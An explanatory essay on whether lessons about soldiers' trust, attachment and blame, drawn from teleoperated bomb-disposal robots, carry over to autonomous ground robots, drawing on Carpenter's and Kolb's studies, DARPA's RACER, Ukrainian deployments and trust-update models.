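# Whether trust lessons from teleoperated robots transfer to autonomous ground teammates

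## Teleoperated robots, autonomous robots and what it means for a lesson to transfer

A military ground robot, also called an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), is a vehicle that moves over land with nobody aboard. Armies use these robots to inspect suspected bombs, haul supplies, clear mines, evacuate the wounded and, more recently, fire weapons. For most of the time soldiers have used them, a person has driven them by remote control. The best known are the small tracked robots used in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the branch that finds bombs and makes them safe. Researchers have learned much of what they know about how soldiers come to trust a robot, grow fond of it or blame it from interviews and surveys of EOD crews.

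Newer ground robots can find their own way across country, and some search for targets. Armies want to use them as wingmen, which are robot vehicles that move with a crewed vehicle or an infantry squad and carry out the tasks its leader assigns. Whether the experience with EOD robots applies to wingmen depends on what changes when a person no longer controls the robot directly.

### One bomb-disposal run, driven two ways

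Suppose a patrol finds a holdall beside a culvert, and the EOD team stops its truck 150 metres short. The operator sets the robot on the road and sits at a console. The robot's camera sends pictures by radio to her screen. She sees loose gravel ahead and a ditch on the right, decides to keep left, and pushes a stick. The console converts the stick's position into a command and sends it by radio to the robot, where the motors turn the tracks. A moment later she sees the result in the next picture and corrects her steering.

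That loop runs continuously for the whole 150 metres. The operator guesses whether the long grass hides a hole, slows for the kerb and stops just short of the bag. Then she tilts the camera, decides that a wire under the flap looks wrong, and asks her team leader for permission to fire a disruptor, a device that breaks a bomb apart before it can detonate. If the picture freezes, the driving stops. An operator in Ukraine's Achilles brigade said in LB.ua's *Українські військові випробували НРК з автономним керуванням ШІ під час бойової операції* (2026) that once the video drops, a person cannot always control the robot properly, so it may halt somewhere dangerous and the unit may lose it.

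Some robots need only a destination. The operator taps a point on a map, a few metres from the bag, and sends the robot off. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the ground. Software rates each patch as passable or not, computes a path through the passable ones, and sends steering and speed commands to the motors. It repeats these steps as new readings arrive. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, said its off-road test vehicles at Fort Irwin in California had to get the same tasks right: perceiving the terrain, planning a path and controlling the vehicle. The U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting* reports that Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas have already worked this way, assigning a vehicle a GPS location and letting it route itself there.

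| Decision in the run | Teleoperated robot | Robot with only a destination |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send a robot, and where to | Team leader | Team leader |
| Which side of the road to take | Operator | **Machine** |
| Whether the long grass hides a hole | Operator | **Machine** |
| How fast to take the kerb | Operator | **Machine** |
| When to give up on a path and try another | Operator | **Machine**, unless the operator steps in |
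| What to do when the radio link fails | Nobody: the robot halts | **Machine** |
| Whether the wire means a bomb | Operator | Operator |
| Whether to fire the disruptor | Team leader | Team leader |

People still make the judgements about the bomb, but the machine takes over the driving. The table includes one decision that autonomy creates, since nobody in the first run chooses what happens after the link fails. The operator also loses her direct knowledge of why the robot moves as it does, which is hard to show in a table. When she drives by hand, she knows why the robot swung left because she steered it, but with the second robot she has to guess.

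### The range of control

Few real machines match either run exactly. Teleoperation is at one end of the range, with a person commanding every movement through a remote link. In waypoint following, a person sets a series of points and the robot drives itself from each to the next, so the person still picks the route. Under supervised autonomy, the robot drives itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. At the far end, people set a whole task, such as taking water to a forward position and coming back, and the machine chooses every action with nobody monitoring it.

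A robot can carry artificial intelligence and still be teleoperated. The Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, has software that its makers trained on combat footage to pick out enemy soldiers. But a person drives it from a tablet, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, so it is teleoperated as far as driving goes.

A supply run by Ukraine's Lava regiment falls somewhere between waypoint following and supervised autonomy. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports that a separate vehicle first drove the route with a lidar to build a three-dimensional model of it. The supply robot then followed the model while its cameras detected the road, the verges and any obstacles. The software drove 93% of the 20 kilometres, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. The operator could also change the route and set the speed for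 individual sections. The commander of the regiment's robot battalion said that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* says the same robot travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention", but the regiment's own figures contradict this.

A single vehicle can also switch between teleoperation and autonomy in the middle of a job. According to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026), the MAUL, a Ford pickup converted to clear mines, can drive itself or take an operator's commands. Supervision lasts only as long as the radio link. If jamming cuts the link and the robot drives on, nobody can stop it until the link returns, even if the manual describes it as supervised.

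Official labels do little to show how autonomous a robot is. The Army describes the vehicle its engineers used at Fort Hood as autonomous, but a caption to the U.S. Air Force's *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (2025) describes it as "semi-autonomous". It is more useful to ask which decisions the machine makes and whether anyone can overrule it while it makes them.

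### Driving that comes from data

Engineers can write driving behaviour as rules. A simple rule might stop the robot whenever the lidar detects anything taller than 20 centimetres within three metres. An engineer chose both numbers, and anybody with the code can look them up. The robot will stop for a boulder, but it will also stop for a tussock of soft grass, and it will drive into a pond because the surface is flat. Each such mistake requires another rule, and in open country engineers keep finding new mistakes for a long time.

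The alternative is to have the machine learn from examples. Engineers collect recordings of terrain together with the right answers, such as whether a patch was passable or what a human driver did there. A neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, takes in the sensor readings and produces a guess. A training program compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next guess closer. After many rounds, the network may handle grass and ponds tolerably well, even though no engineer wrote rules for either.

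The method needs a lot of data. DARPA (2022) reported that each vehicle in its off-road programme, RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), collected four terabytes of sensor readings an hour to support this kind of learning. The programme began in 2021, and its main product is a software "stack" for use on many different vehicles. Shortridge (2026), in *RACER's Finish Line*, describes the stack as a collection of "algorithms, datasets, and neural network models".

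The Ukrainian firm Tencore's AI KIT, a module that lets its ground robots steer themselves, combines learning from examples with written rules. Engineers first taught the system to tell ruts in snow from untracked ground, then in spring moved on to forest roads, tree belts and broken tracks, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026). UNIAN's *В Україні вперше у світі НРК виконав місію під керуванням штучного інтелекту* reports that, off-road, the module looks for roads or ruts left by other vehicles, judges whether the way is passable, and assesses obstacles such as fallen trees and wrecks. Tencore's programmers also set fixed rules for how the robot should proceed once it detects that the link is lost.

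An autonomous robot's good driving on ground that resembles its training examples is weak evidence of how it will drive on other ground, so a crew can learn little about how it will handle mud in April from a winter of clean runs along snow ruts. New training can also change how the robot drives without changing its hull, tracks or serial number. By contrast, an operator who learned a teleoperated robot's quirks in February could count on most of them in May.

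### Ground robots in late 2026

Ukraine uses ground robots on a far larger scale than any army before it. Its forces carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions with them in October 2026, the first month above 30,000, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. BGR reports that the defence ministry ordered 25,000 vehicles in the first half of the year, and counts about 550 models from 270 domestic makers. Ukraine also used robots for minelaying, breaching obstacles, deception, flank security and armed attack in Operation Vivaldi, its counteroffensive around Lyman, according to Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*.

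People still do most of the driving. UNIAN, drawing on the Associated Press, describes a soldier who directs robot missions from a basement near Kostiantynivka, less than ten kilometres from the front. These remotely operated vehicles cost from about $1,000 to $64,000, and a platoon may lose three or four in a week. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's artificial intelligence centre, told the AP that the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not complete autonomy.

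Where robots have autonomy, it is usually there to compensate for a lost link. The AI KIT's main purpose is to keep the robot moving, rather than leave it standing in the open, when jamming cuts off both the operator and the satellite coordinates. By November Tencore had delivered a little more than 20 of the modules and was preparing 210 more. Together these would equip less than 1% of the 25,000 vehicles ordered in half a year. The true share is higher because other firms also supply such software, but the small number suggests that Ukrainian operators still do most of the driving by remote control.

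The publicity is stronger than the evidence in those numbers. In late August the Achilles brigade used robots with the AI KIT on a 17-hour route, and Tencore later called this the world's first operation of its kind. But Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in an interview published on 11 November, the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the first. The Lava regiment also claims that its own run was the first. Both accounts come from the units and firms involved, and each describes a single mission in a war with a thousand robot missions a day.

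American work has gone further in autonomy but has seen much less use. On 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles hunted for simulated enemies at Fort Knox, Kentucky, at the request of U.S. European Command, which wanted to know whether such machines could scout ahead of its troops. The operator began with a simulated tip from satellite imagery. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which relays the Army's own article, he only had to mark a grid over a passable corridor to set the route, and the vehicles then assessed the terrain with their own sensors. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that one vehicle then climbed a hill while three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others came forward to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about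 300 yards away.

A person received a cropped image of each thing the vehicle's sensors detected and decided what to do about it. DARPA's technical adviser, Jason Gregory, described movement and detection as wholly autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes him, from DARPA's post, as saying that the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger".

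This division of labour is older than RACER. Breaking Defense's *Army Robots Hunt Tanks In Project Convergence* (2020) reported that two Army scout robots crossed the Yuma desert and identified mock enemies by themselves that year, while a human kept the decision to shoot. RACER has mostly added better driving over rough ground. In its March 2023 tests, the vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours on the course, averaging ten miles an hour among rocks, ditches and trees.

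The Fort Knox demonstration is weak evidence about soldiers. The strike was simulated, the operators sat in a control room, and about two dozen official visitors watched. No infantryman had to walk behind the vehicles and depend on their decisions. DARPA has scheduled further tests for December, this time with serving soldiers.

### Trust, attachment, blame and their neighbours

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. For example, a squad leader who has to cross open ground trusts the robot in front if the leader believes it will find a covered route. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act without checking or replacing it. Trust and reliance don't always go together. A sergeant who thinks the robot is useless may still let it drive all night because he has nobody to spare, while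 another who praises it may keep a thumb on the stop button.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the robot performs in the current conditions. A crew with calibrated trust leaves the robot alone on gravel, where it seldom errs, and takes over on flooded ground, where it often bogs down. More trust is therefore no improvement if the robot's performance does not justify it.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular robot. People who are attached to a robot may be distressed when it is lost or reluctant to risk it, and may want it repaired even when offered an identical new one. Attachment differs from self-extension, which is an operator's sense that the robot is part of himself or herself. For example, an operator might say "I can't reach" when the robot's arm is too short.

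Blame and responsibility are also easy to confuse. Suppose a supply robot hits a sentry. The platoon holds the operator at fault, and that judgement is blame. An inquiry then finds that the officer who sent the robot down an unlit lane, against standing orders, must answer for the injury. He is responsible by legal or moral standards, even if no one in the platoon blames him.

### When a lesson transfers

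A trust lesson from teleoperated robots transfers to autonomous ones if its cause is still present when the robot, rather than a human operator, chooses its actions. Applying this test requires stating the lesson, identifying its cause, and checking whether that cause remains under autonomous control.

One plausible lesson from teleoperation is that operators lose confidence in a robot when its video lags, because they steer by an old picture and overshoot. The lag comes from sending video and commands over the radio. A robot that computes its steering on board avoids this delay, so the lesson doesn't apply to its driving. But at Fort Knox, a person still had to judge each target from an image sent over a link, and a late image can mislead that person just as badly. The same lesson can therefore apply to a vehicle's shooting but not its driving, so transfer has to be tested separately for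 each function.

Other lessons don't depend on who steers the robot. If soldiers value a robot because it goes where one of them would otherwise have to go, they have the same reason to value one that steers itself.

The test has limits. Many lessons have several causes, which interviews with bomb technicians seldom separate, so part of a lesson may carry over while the rest does not. If a lesson fails the test, its opposite is not necessarily true, because a new cause may produce the same behaviour. For example, an operator who no longer has to deal with lag may still distrust the robot because she cannot tell why it turned. Finally, a cause can come and go within one mission. The operator of a supervised robot can take over at any moment, but only while the link is up.

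## What crews learned from the robots they drove

Two American doctoral dissertations give direct evidence of how soldiers regard the robots they drive. Both researchers questioned soldiers in 2011, when crews in Iraq and Afghanistan were using teleoperated robots against roadside bombs. Both knew of press stories about troops who had grown fond of the machines. One researcher interviewed 23 people at length, while the other surveyed several hundred and found much less fondness than he had expected.

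### Twenty-three bomb technicians

In *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) asked how EOD personnel work with their robots from day to day and how they feel about them. Participants had to have served in the US military, trained on robots and used them in the field for some time. She excluded anyone whose experience was only with drones or fully autonomous robots, so her findings concern teleoperated robots.

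Carpenter advertised with fliers and on Facebook and LinkedIn, but word of mouth worked best, with one participant leading her to the next. Her advertisements did not ask for bomb technicians, yet all 23 participants came from explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). Twenty-two were men, 15 served in the Army, and their ages ranged from 22 to 49. Each answered a questionnaire and then talked for about 40 minutes, nine in coffee shops and 14 over Skype. Carpenter judged 23 to be enough because she had stopped hearing anything new. This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of feelings bomb technicians have about robots, but it can't show how common those feelings are, because participants recruited people they knew and people with a good robot story may be more eager to talk.

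She asked everyone to define a robot, once on the questionnaire and again at the end of the interview. Every questionnaire answer included "tool", "device", "machine" or some form of "mechanical". Rashad, an Army sergeant (all names are pseudonyms), said crews use robots "because they're expendable".

Many of the technicians complained about their robots. Sarah, who drove robots for the Army, described losing the radio link for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot faced. She had learned to stop, turn the cameras until she had her bearings, and start again. Aaron said that a robot would sometimes spin in circles on its way to a bomb, for no reason he could find. If his team felt anything towards the robots, he said, it was "anger and frustration". Mino, an Air Force sergeant, never had much confidence in his robot because the batteries died or it swerved into things.

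Crews still sent the robots out. Jeremy, an Army team leader, said that without one he would have to put on the bomb suit and walk up to the device himself. Crews could rely on a robot much more than they trusted it, because sending one that might fail was still better than risking a person's life.

Some technicians talked about the robot as part of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called it an extension of his hands. Simon, a long-serving Marine, thought he could recognise a driver's attitude in the way a robot moved, though he admitted that people say this partly as a joke. Jed, a Navy team leader, wanted his ideal robot to be a complete human avatar, with all his abilities and none of his body's limits. In *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview with the Center for the Study of the Drone, Carpenter likened this sense of self to what a video game player may feel for an avatar. Experiments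 can test self-extension more directly than interviews.

Others described their robots more like pets or colleagues. Wade called his robot Fido and kept it clean, charged and safely stowed. His reasons were partly practical, since if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Brady's team named their tracked bomb-disposal robot, a TALON, Elly. He would coax it with "C'mon, honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week, with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots.

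Such names may mean less than they seem to. Connor said the point was to be funny and keep morale up. Jed's younger team named its robots, while an older team he served with never thought of it. In the book based on the dissertation, Carpenter reports that participants gave loneliness, boredom, humour and time spent with a particular machine among their reasons for treating a robot as lifelike.

Jed described mixed feelings about losing a robot. He was angry that somebody had blown it up, mostly because his team had lost a capability and he was now a step closer to having to get out of the truck. He was also a little melancholy about a machine that had "given its life", and happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not a person. He added, "Poor little fella." Ben, an Air Force sergeant, also felt a loss, but a far smaller one than losing a friend. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment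 to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, an article from the university's news office, that some crews told Carpenter they had held funerals for their robots.

The most important question for a commander is whether any of this kept a robot out of danger. Carpenter asked Brady, who answered "yes and no". He would rather lose a robot than a person, and his unit had spares, so he didn't expect to miss a particular machine. But each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another. His reluctance was practical, and he said he would still send it. According to Armstrong, the technicians told Carpenter that the risk of destruction did not affect whether they sent the robot.

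The technicians described their own conduct from memory. Carpenter did not watch missions or check their accounts against what they did, and few professionals would readily admit to risking a colleague for the sake of a machine. Her work gives no good reason to think attachment changed decisions, but it could not have detected a small effect, such as a driver hesitating for a minute before sending a favourite robot forward.

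### A survey that expected bonds

In *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments*, Kolb (2012), a career Army officer, set out to measure how strongly soldiers bond with robots. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, he was given a hypothetical about a squad leader who must send either the squad's trusted robot or a disliked, careless private into a cave full of armed fighters. The robot would take more than 60 days to replace, while the Army could replace the private in 24 hours. The rule is that people come before equipment, but Kolb wanted to know whether soldiers saw their robots as equipment.

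He expected operators to form bonds with their robots, though weaker ones than with people. He also expected those who drove ground robots to form stronger bonds with them than drone pilots would with their drones, because ground crews work closer to the machine. He thought combat would intensify all these bonds.

Kolb ran his questionnaire online for two and a half weeks in September 2011. He advertised it on the Army's main web portal and emailed contacts who worked with robots. The link drew 815 clicks, and about 530 respondents had used a robot. Of these, 62% mostly flew drones, 30% mostly drove ground robots, and the rest used both equally. Most respondents had therefore never driven a robot up to a bomb, and only 57 gave EOD as their job.

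Only 34% of the robot users had named their robot. Kolb had expected a majority, partly because 21 of the 30 Roomba vacuum cleaner owners in an earlier study had named theirs. Just 38 soldiers had used an ordinary human name, and 26 had chosen "Johnny 5", after the robot in the film *Short Circuit*. Asked how to treat a military robot, 64% said as a piece of equipment and 30% as a member of the team. If the robot were destroyed in combat, 40% would be "not sorry at all", 31% would be only slightly sad, and 11% would be very or extremely sad.

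Among robot users, 84% would be very sad or devastated if the teammate they liked best were wounded, and 41% would feel that way about the teammate they liked least. Far fewer than 41% would feel that way if their robot were completely destroyed.

The answers from ground and air operators differ in a way that helps to separate the signs of attachment from attachment itself.

| Answer in Kolb's survey | Ground robot operators | Drone operators |
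|---|---|---|
| Had named the robot | 42% | 26% |
| Had given it a military rank | 9% | 4% |
| Had given it a medal or badge | 9% | 5% |
| Would treat it as equipment | 63% | 67% |
| Called it "not at all intelligent" | 52% | 28% |
| Would be "not sorry at all" if it were destroyed | 42% | 39% |
| Would want it repaired, not replaced | 63% | 72% |
| Thought robots would definitely save many lives | 60% | 77% |

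Ground operators were much more likely to name their robots, but no sadder at the thought of losing them. They also thought their robots less intelligent. Naming is therefore a poor measure of attachment, and Connor's story suggests it may have more to do with a team's sense of humour. The gap in naming was statistically significant in Kolb's tests, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large. But such tests assume a random sample, and his respondents were volunteers, so the percentages describe only the people who answered, not the Army as a whole.

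The table can't show what autonomy alone does to attachment. Most of the drone operators used the Shadow, which can land itself and follow waypoints, and Kolb thought this might explain why drone operators rated their machines as more intelligent. But drone operators also work further from their machines and do a different job.

Kolb's survey supports the conclusion that mild fondness for robots was common among the soldiers he surveyed and strong attachment was rare. Three in five robot users would feel at least slightly sad to lose their robot. Sixteen people, or 2.9% of the robot users, had given their robot a name, a rank and a decoration, and half of those sixteen would be very or extremely sad to lose it. Kolb concluded that most robot operators form no emotional bond with their robots, but in his abstract he went further than these figures support, reporting little or no tendency to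 bond "under any conditions".

Kolb's results on combat are suggestive but hard to interpret. Among robot users who had come under attack more than five times, 45% had named their robot and 14% had decorated it. Among those who had never worked with a robot in combat, the figures were 23% and 1%. Kolb suggested that combat may help bonds to begin. But soldiers most often decorated their robots with the Combat Action Badge, which the Army typically gives to people the enemy has attacked, so crews have little reason to put one on a robot that has never been in combat. The TALON, a ground robot, also made up a larger share of the robots in combat than of robots overall. Since ground crews name their robots more often, some of the gap in naming may come from the type of robot.

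At the end, 326 people added comments. In 43 of these, by Kolb's count, people wrote that robots are only tools, and he suspected that many of them had guessed his hypothesis and wanted to go on record against it. In another 35, people wrote that a robot is only as good as its operator. "A robot is only as smart as the operator using it," wrote one bomb technician. A soldier who had used a TALON on bombs in Baghdad in 2007 and 2008 wrote that the judgement and knowledge had stayed with the operator.

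Some commenters also wrote warmly about their robots. One engineer drove a TALON in Iraq for a year, and his company adopted it as a mascot in place of a pet. He wrote that he treated it like "a more disposable limb". Another soldier estimated that about 30 robots had each taken a blast meant for him. Each loss made him sad, but also happy that none of his team had died. A third, though, said he wasn't attached to any one robot because crews swapped and repaired them so often.

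### Scooby-Doo and the two studies

The story of Scooby-Doo predates both dissertations. Garreau (2007) told it in the *Washington Post* article *Bots on The Ground*, and Kolb repeats it on his first page. In January 2005, a Navy bomb technician brought a box to a robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. It held the remains of his robot, Scooby-Doo, which a bomb had blown to pieces. The biggest piece was the small head with the camera, which had a list of the robot's missions painted on its side. Ted Bogosh, the Marine master sergeant who ran the shop, said the robot was beyond repair and offered a new one. The technician was visibly upset and insisted he wanted Scooby-Doo back.

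A different version had appeared in the press a year earlier. In *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*, Rothstein (2006) reported that Colin Angle, chief executive of the robot maker iRobot, told the story at a technology conference. Angle said that a group of soldiers grieved for Scooby Doo after 35 successful missions, and that one of them begged the repair technicians to fix it "because he saved my life".

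Neither version comes from the technician himself. Bogosh was recalling a scene from two years before, and Angle ran a company that sold robots to the Army. There is no particular reason to doubt that a distressed man came in with a box, but he was one technician in a war that used thousands of robots, and the story spread because it was striking. In Kolb's survey, he would probably have been among the 11% who said they would be very or extremely sad.

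Soldiers can also want an old robot back for practical reasons rather than out of grief. Kolb asked whether soldiers would prefer a damaged robot repaired or replaced, a question he wrote with Scooby-Doo in mind, and 69% chose repair. Several said they would take whichever was cheaper for the Army, and another wanted whichever was quicker. Brady, in Carpenter's interviews, wanted to keep a robot whose controls he knew. The technician at Camp Victory may have had practical reasons as well as an emotional one.

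The studies by Carpenter and Kolb, who later wrote the foreword to Carpenter's book, disagree less than their reputations suggest. Carpenter also found little evidence that technicians felt for a robot what they would feel for a friend or colleague. She looked for any moment when a robot meant something to its operator, and most people will describe one if they talk for 40 minutes. Kolb looked for a bond he could compare with one between soldiers. If Jed had filled in Kolb's questionnaire, he would have had to choose one answer between "not sorry at all" and "extremely sad", which could not have recorded his mix of anger, relief and melancholy. The samples also differed, since all of Carpenter's participants came from bomb disposal and few of Kolb's did.

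Press coverage widened the gap. Carpenter told her university's news office that she wondered whether attachment could harm outcomes on the battlefield and was especially concerned about future robots that look like people or animals. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented this possibility as her conclusion and added a Reddit user's report of a robot that had received a 21-gun salute. It left out the technicians' statements that their decisions had not changed. IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots* included a photograph of a wrecked PackBot, iRobot's small tracked robot, in the company's corporate museum. The caption described the robot as "killed in the line of duty".

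Of the three sources, Kolb's survey is the best evidence of how common strong attachment was, even though its respondents were volunteers. Carpenter's interviews are better evidence of why it arose. The Scooby-Doo story can show little more than that a soldier could take the loss of a robot hard.

### Ukrainian crews and cheap robots

American bomb technicians might keep one robot for months. Ukrainian crews often can't, because a platoon may lose several in a week. The Achilles brigade operator's account of lost video and the report on the soldier in the basement near Kostiantynivka, both from 2026, describe problems of control and supply but no bond with a particular robot. This is weak evidence that bonds are absent, because the journalists were reporting on missions, not feelings. A reporter who asked Bogosh's customer only about radio range might have missed his attachment too.

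Ukraine's use of robots makes some kinds of attachment less likely. President Zelensky ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots in April, and the roles Ryan lists for them in Operation Vivaldi include exploding vehicles, which crews expect to lose on the first successful run. An operator has no time to learn such a machine's quirks, let alone paint a battle record on it. If attachment comes mainly from months with the same robot, Ukrainian crews should feel less of it than Carpenter's technicians did. If it comes mainly from gratitude, the result is harder to predict, because a supply robot that takes a drone strike has still spared the person who would have carried the load. Kolb's respondent who had lost 30 robots still felt something for each of them.

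### Three lessons and their causes

How much crews trusted a teleoperated robot depended on its hardware, its radio link and its driver's skill, apparently because these determined whether a command produced the intended movement. Simon told Carpenter that a robot is no good if its operator is no good, and that crews get into trouble when they don't know the robot's limits. This lesson has solid support because people in both studies volunteered it, although neither researcher compared trust with a robot's actual failure rate. The lesson applies only to trust, not to reliance, since crews sometimes relied on robots they distrusted because the alternative was to send a person.

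Operators' attachment to their robots varied but was usually mild, and it seldom changed their decisions because holding the robot back usually meant sending a person. The attachment seems to have had several causes: gratitude to a machine that took the blast, long use of a particular robot, the sense that it was part of the operator, and the jokes and loneliness of a small team. Neither study shows how much each one contributed. The evidence that attachment was mild is fairly good, but the evidence that it seldom changed decisions rests on what technicians said about themselves.

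When a teleoperated robot made a bad move, the driver usually got the blame, apparently because the driver had commanded the move and everyone on the team knew it. Ben told Carpenter about a friend whose robot was hit by a bomb while he was using it to work on the bomb. The next day there was a sign outside with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" According to Armstrong, some operators also felt frustrated when a robot broke down because they thought it reflected badly on them.

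This third lesson has the least evidence behind it. The sign was a joke about a wrecked machine, not an injured person. Kolb's 35 comments are about skill in general, and more than a dozen come from people writing about drones. The lesson also has an exception, since operators faulted the robot when it did something nobody had commanded, as when Aaron's robot spun in circles. Neither researcher asked whom soldiers would blame if a robot hurt someone, though experimenters have since asked people this directly. The lesson is a reasonable inference from how crews talked about good and bad driving, but neither researcher measured it.

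## How trust forms when the robot chooses its own route

Crews who drove bomb-disposal robots trusted them to the extent that the robots moved as intended when the crews pushed the stick. A soldier who gives a robot only a destination has no steering command to compare its movement with. She still expects it to take a certain route, such as passing to the left of a fallen tree, and finds out whether she was right. But she is predicting a choice that software makes, and years of driving by hand give her little practice at that.

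### Trust as a running prediction

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, adapted three existing models to trust in *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation* (2019). One of them, from model-based control, describes this kind of learning. A controller of this type keeps an internal model of the machine it controls. It predicts what the machine will do next, compares the prediction with the sensor readings, and uses the difference to correct the model. In the case of trust, the internal model is the soldier's idea of the robot. She expects a movement, sees what the robot does, and corrects her idea of it.

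The simplest rule with this structure is:

new expectation = old expectation + s × (what happened − old expectation)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single event counts. Gao and Lee (2006) had already modelled trust in almost the same way in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. In their rule, trust after each event is a weighted average of earlier trust and the person's current belief about what the automation can do, plus random variation. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) set out the full rule in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*.

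As an invented example, suppose a good run counts as 1, a bad one counts as 0, s is 0.2, and a soldier starts at 0.5, meaning she expects the robot to succeed half the time. Ten good runs in a row raise her expectation to 0.95. One bad run then lowers it to 0.76, and she needs seven more good runs to return to 0.95. The rule gives successes and failures the same weight, but when she already expects success, a failure changes her expectation more than another success does because it is further from what she expected.

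People seem to react to failures more strongly than that. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists three regularities: trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, and trust stabilizes with repeated use of the same automation. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) also cites earlier experiments in which failures had the stronger effect. If a failure counts twice as much in the example, with s at 0.4, the soldier's trust drops to 0.57 and needs ten good runs to recover.

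The experiments behind these models took place in conditions very different from combat on rough ground. In one of the earliest, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the equation fitted to those ratings may apply only to that experiment. The general pattern of expectation and correction is therefore better supported than any particular value of s, and such a rule is unsuitable for calculating how many good runs a robot needs to gain a platoon's trust.

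A supervisor can also correct her expectation only when she sees what the robot did. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used responses from 51 people to fit a model in which supervisor and machine have only occasional contact and good and bad performance can have unequal effects. That is closer to the position of a sergeant with a supply robot, who may glance at the screen once every few minutes. If the robot nearly tips into a ditch between two glances and then arrives on time, the sergeant counts the trip as a success. A driver would almost certainly have noticed the near miss, because she would have been steering.

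In Gao and Lee's model, a person's preference for automation over manual control depends on the difference between their trust in the machine and their self-confidence. Two soldiers who trust a robot equally can therefore treat it differently if one is sure he could drive the route better.

### What a driver never had to judge in the machine

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, sorts the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present job.

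Someone who sends a robot to a point on a map has to judge its performance, its process, and whether its priorities match their own. A bomb technician driving a TALON judged its performance all day, since the battery might die or the link might drop. She rarely had to judge its process while driving, because she decided how to get around a ditch herself. She also didn't have to judge its priorities, because it only carried out the last movement she had commanded.

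Process is hardest to judge when the robot has learned to drive from training data. Sheridan (2019) wrote in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that understanding how very large neural networks reach their decisions is "essentially not even possible". A crew can still infer something about the process from the results. If the robot has gone round every puddle for a month, its crew will expect it to go round the next one. Lee and See allow for such inferences, but they also report that trust with a single basis is fragile. A crew that knows the robot only by its results can't tell whether one bad choice was a fluke or a sign of many more.

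Armies already have a practice, called mission command, for trusting subordinates who choose their own methods. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commander explains the purpose and desired outcome of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it, following the principle of "what not how". This works between people partly because a sergeant understands, without being told, that a patrol should not walk along a skyline. A robot applies only the priorities its engineers wrote down or its training examples happened to contain. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) argues that autonomy strains trust both when a robot makes a mistake and when it merely appears to follow priorities that conflict with the team's.

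People can trust a machine's hardware without trusting its choices. *Understanding Is Key* reports what railway signallers thought of software that sets train routes. They rated its mechanical reliability fairly high and agreed that it performs well when trains run normally, but they strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves. Even so, they did not distrust it enough to switch it off completely.

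Lee and See call this kind of discrimination functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust in each part of a system depends on that part's abilities instead of those of the whole system. A squad that made the same distinction might trust a robot's tracks and motors but doubt its choice of route. However, the signallers had used their software at work and seen how it coped on good days and bad ones, experience that a squad that received its robot last week doesn't have.

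### Splitting a robot's record into parts

A simple calculation shows why a good record as a driven robot says little about the same robot when it picks its own way. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a driven robot completes a run only if the hull (including its motors, tracks and battery) keeps working, the radio link holds and the driver steers well. Give these chances of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, and assume that they are independent of one another:

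0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.94

Under teleoperation, the robot gets through on 94% of its runs. If software then chooses the route and drives the same hull without needing the link, only the hull's record still applies. With a hull success rate of 99%, route choice has to succeed about 95% of the time (0.94 ÷ 0.99) to match the old figure. The runs that people drove provide no evidence of whether it does, so route choice needs its own record, built from more than a handful of clean runs.

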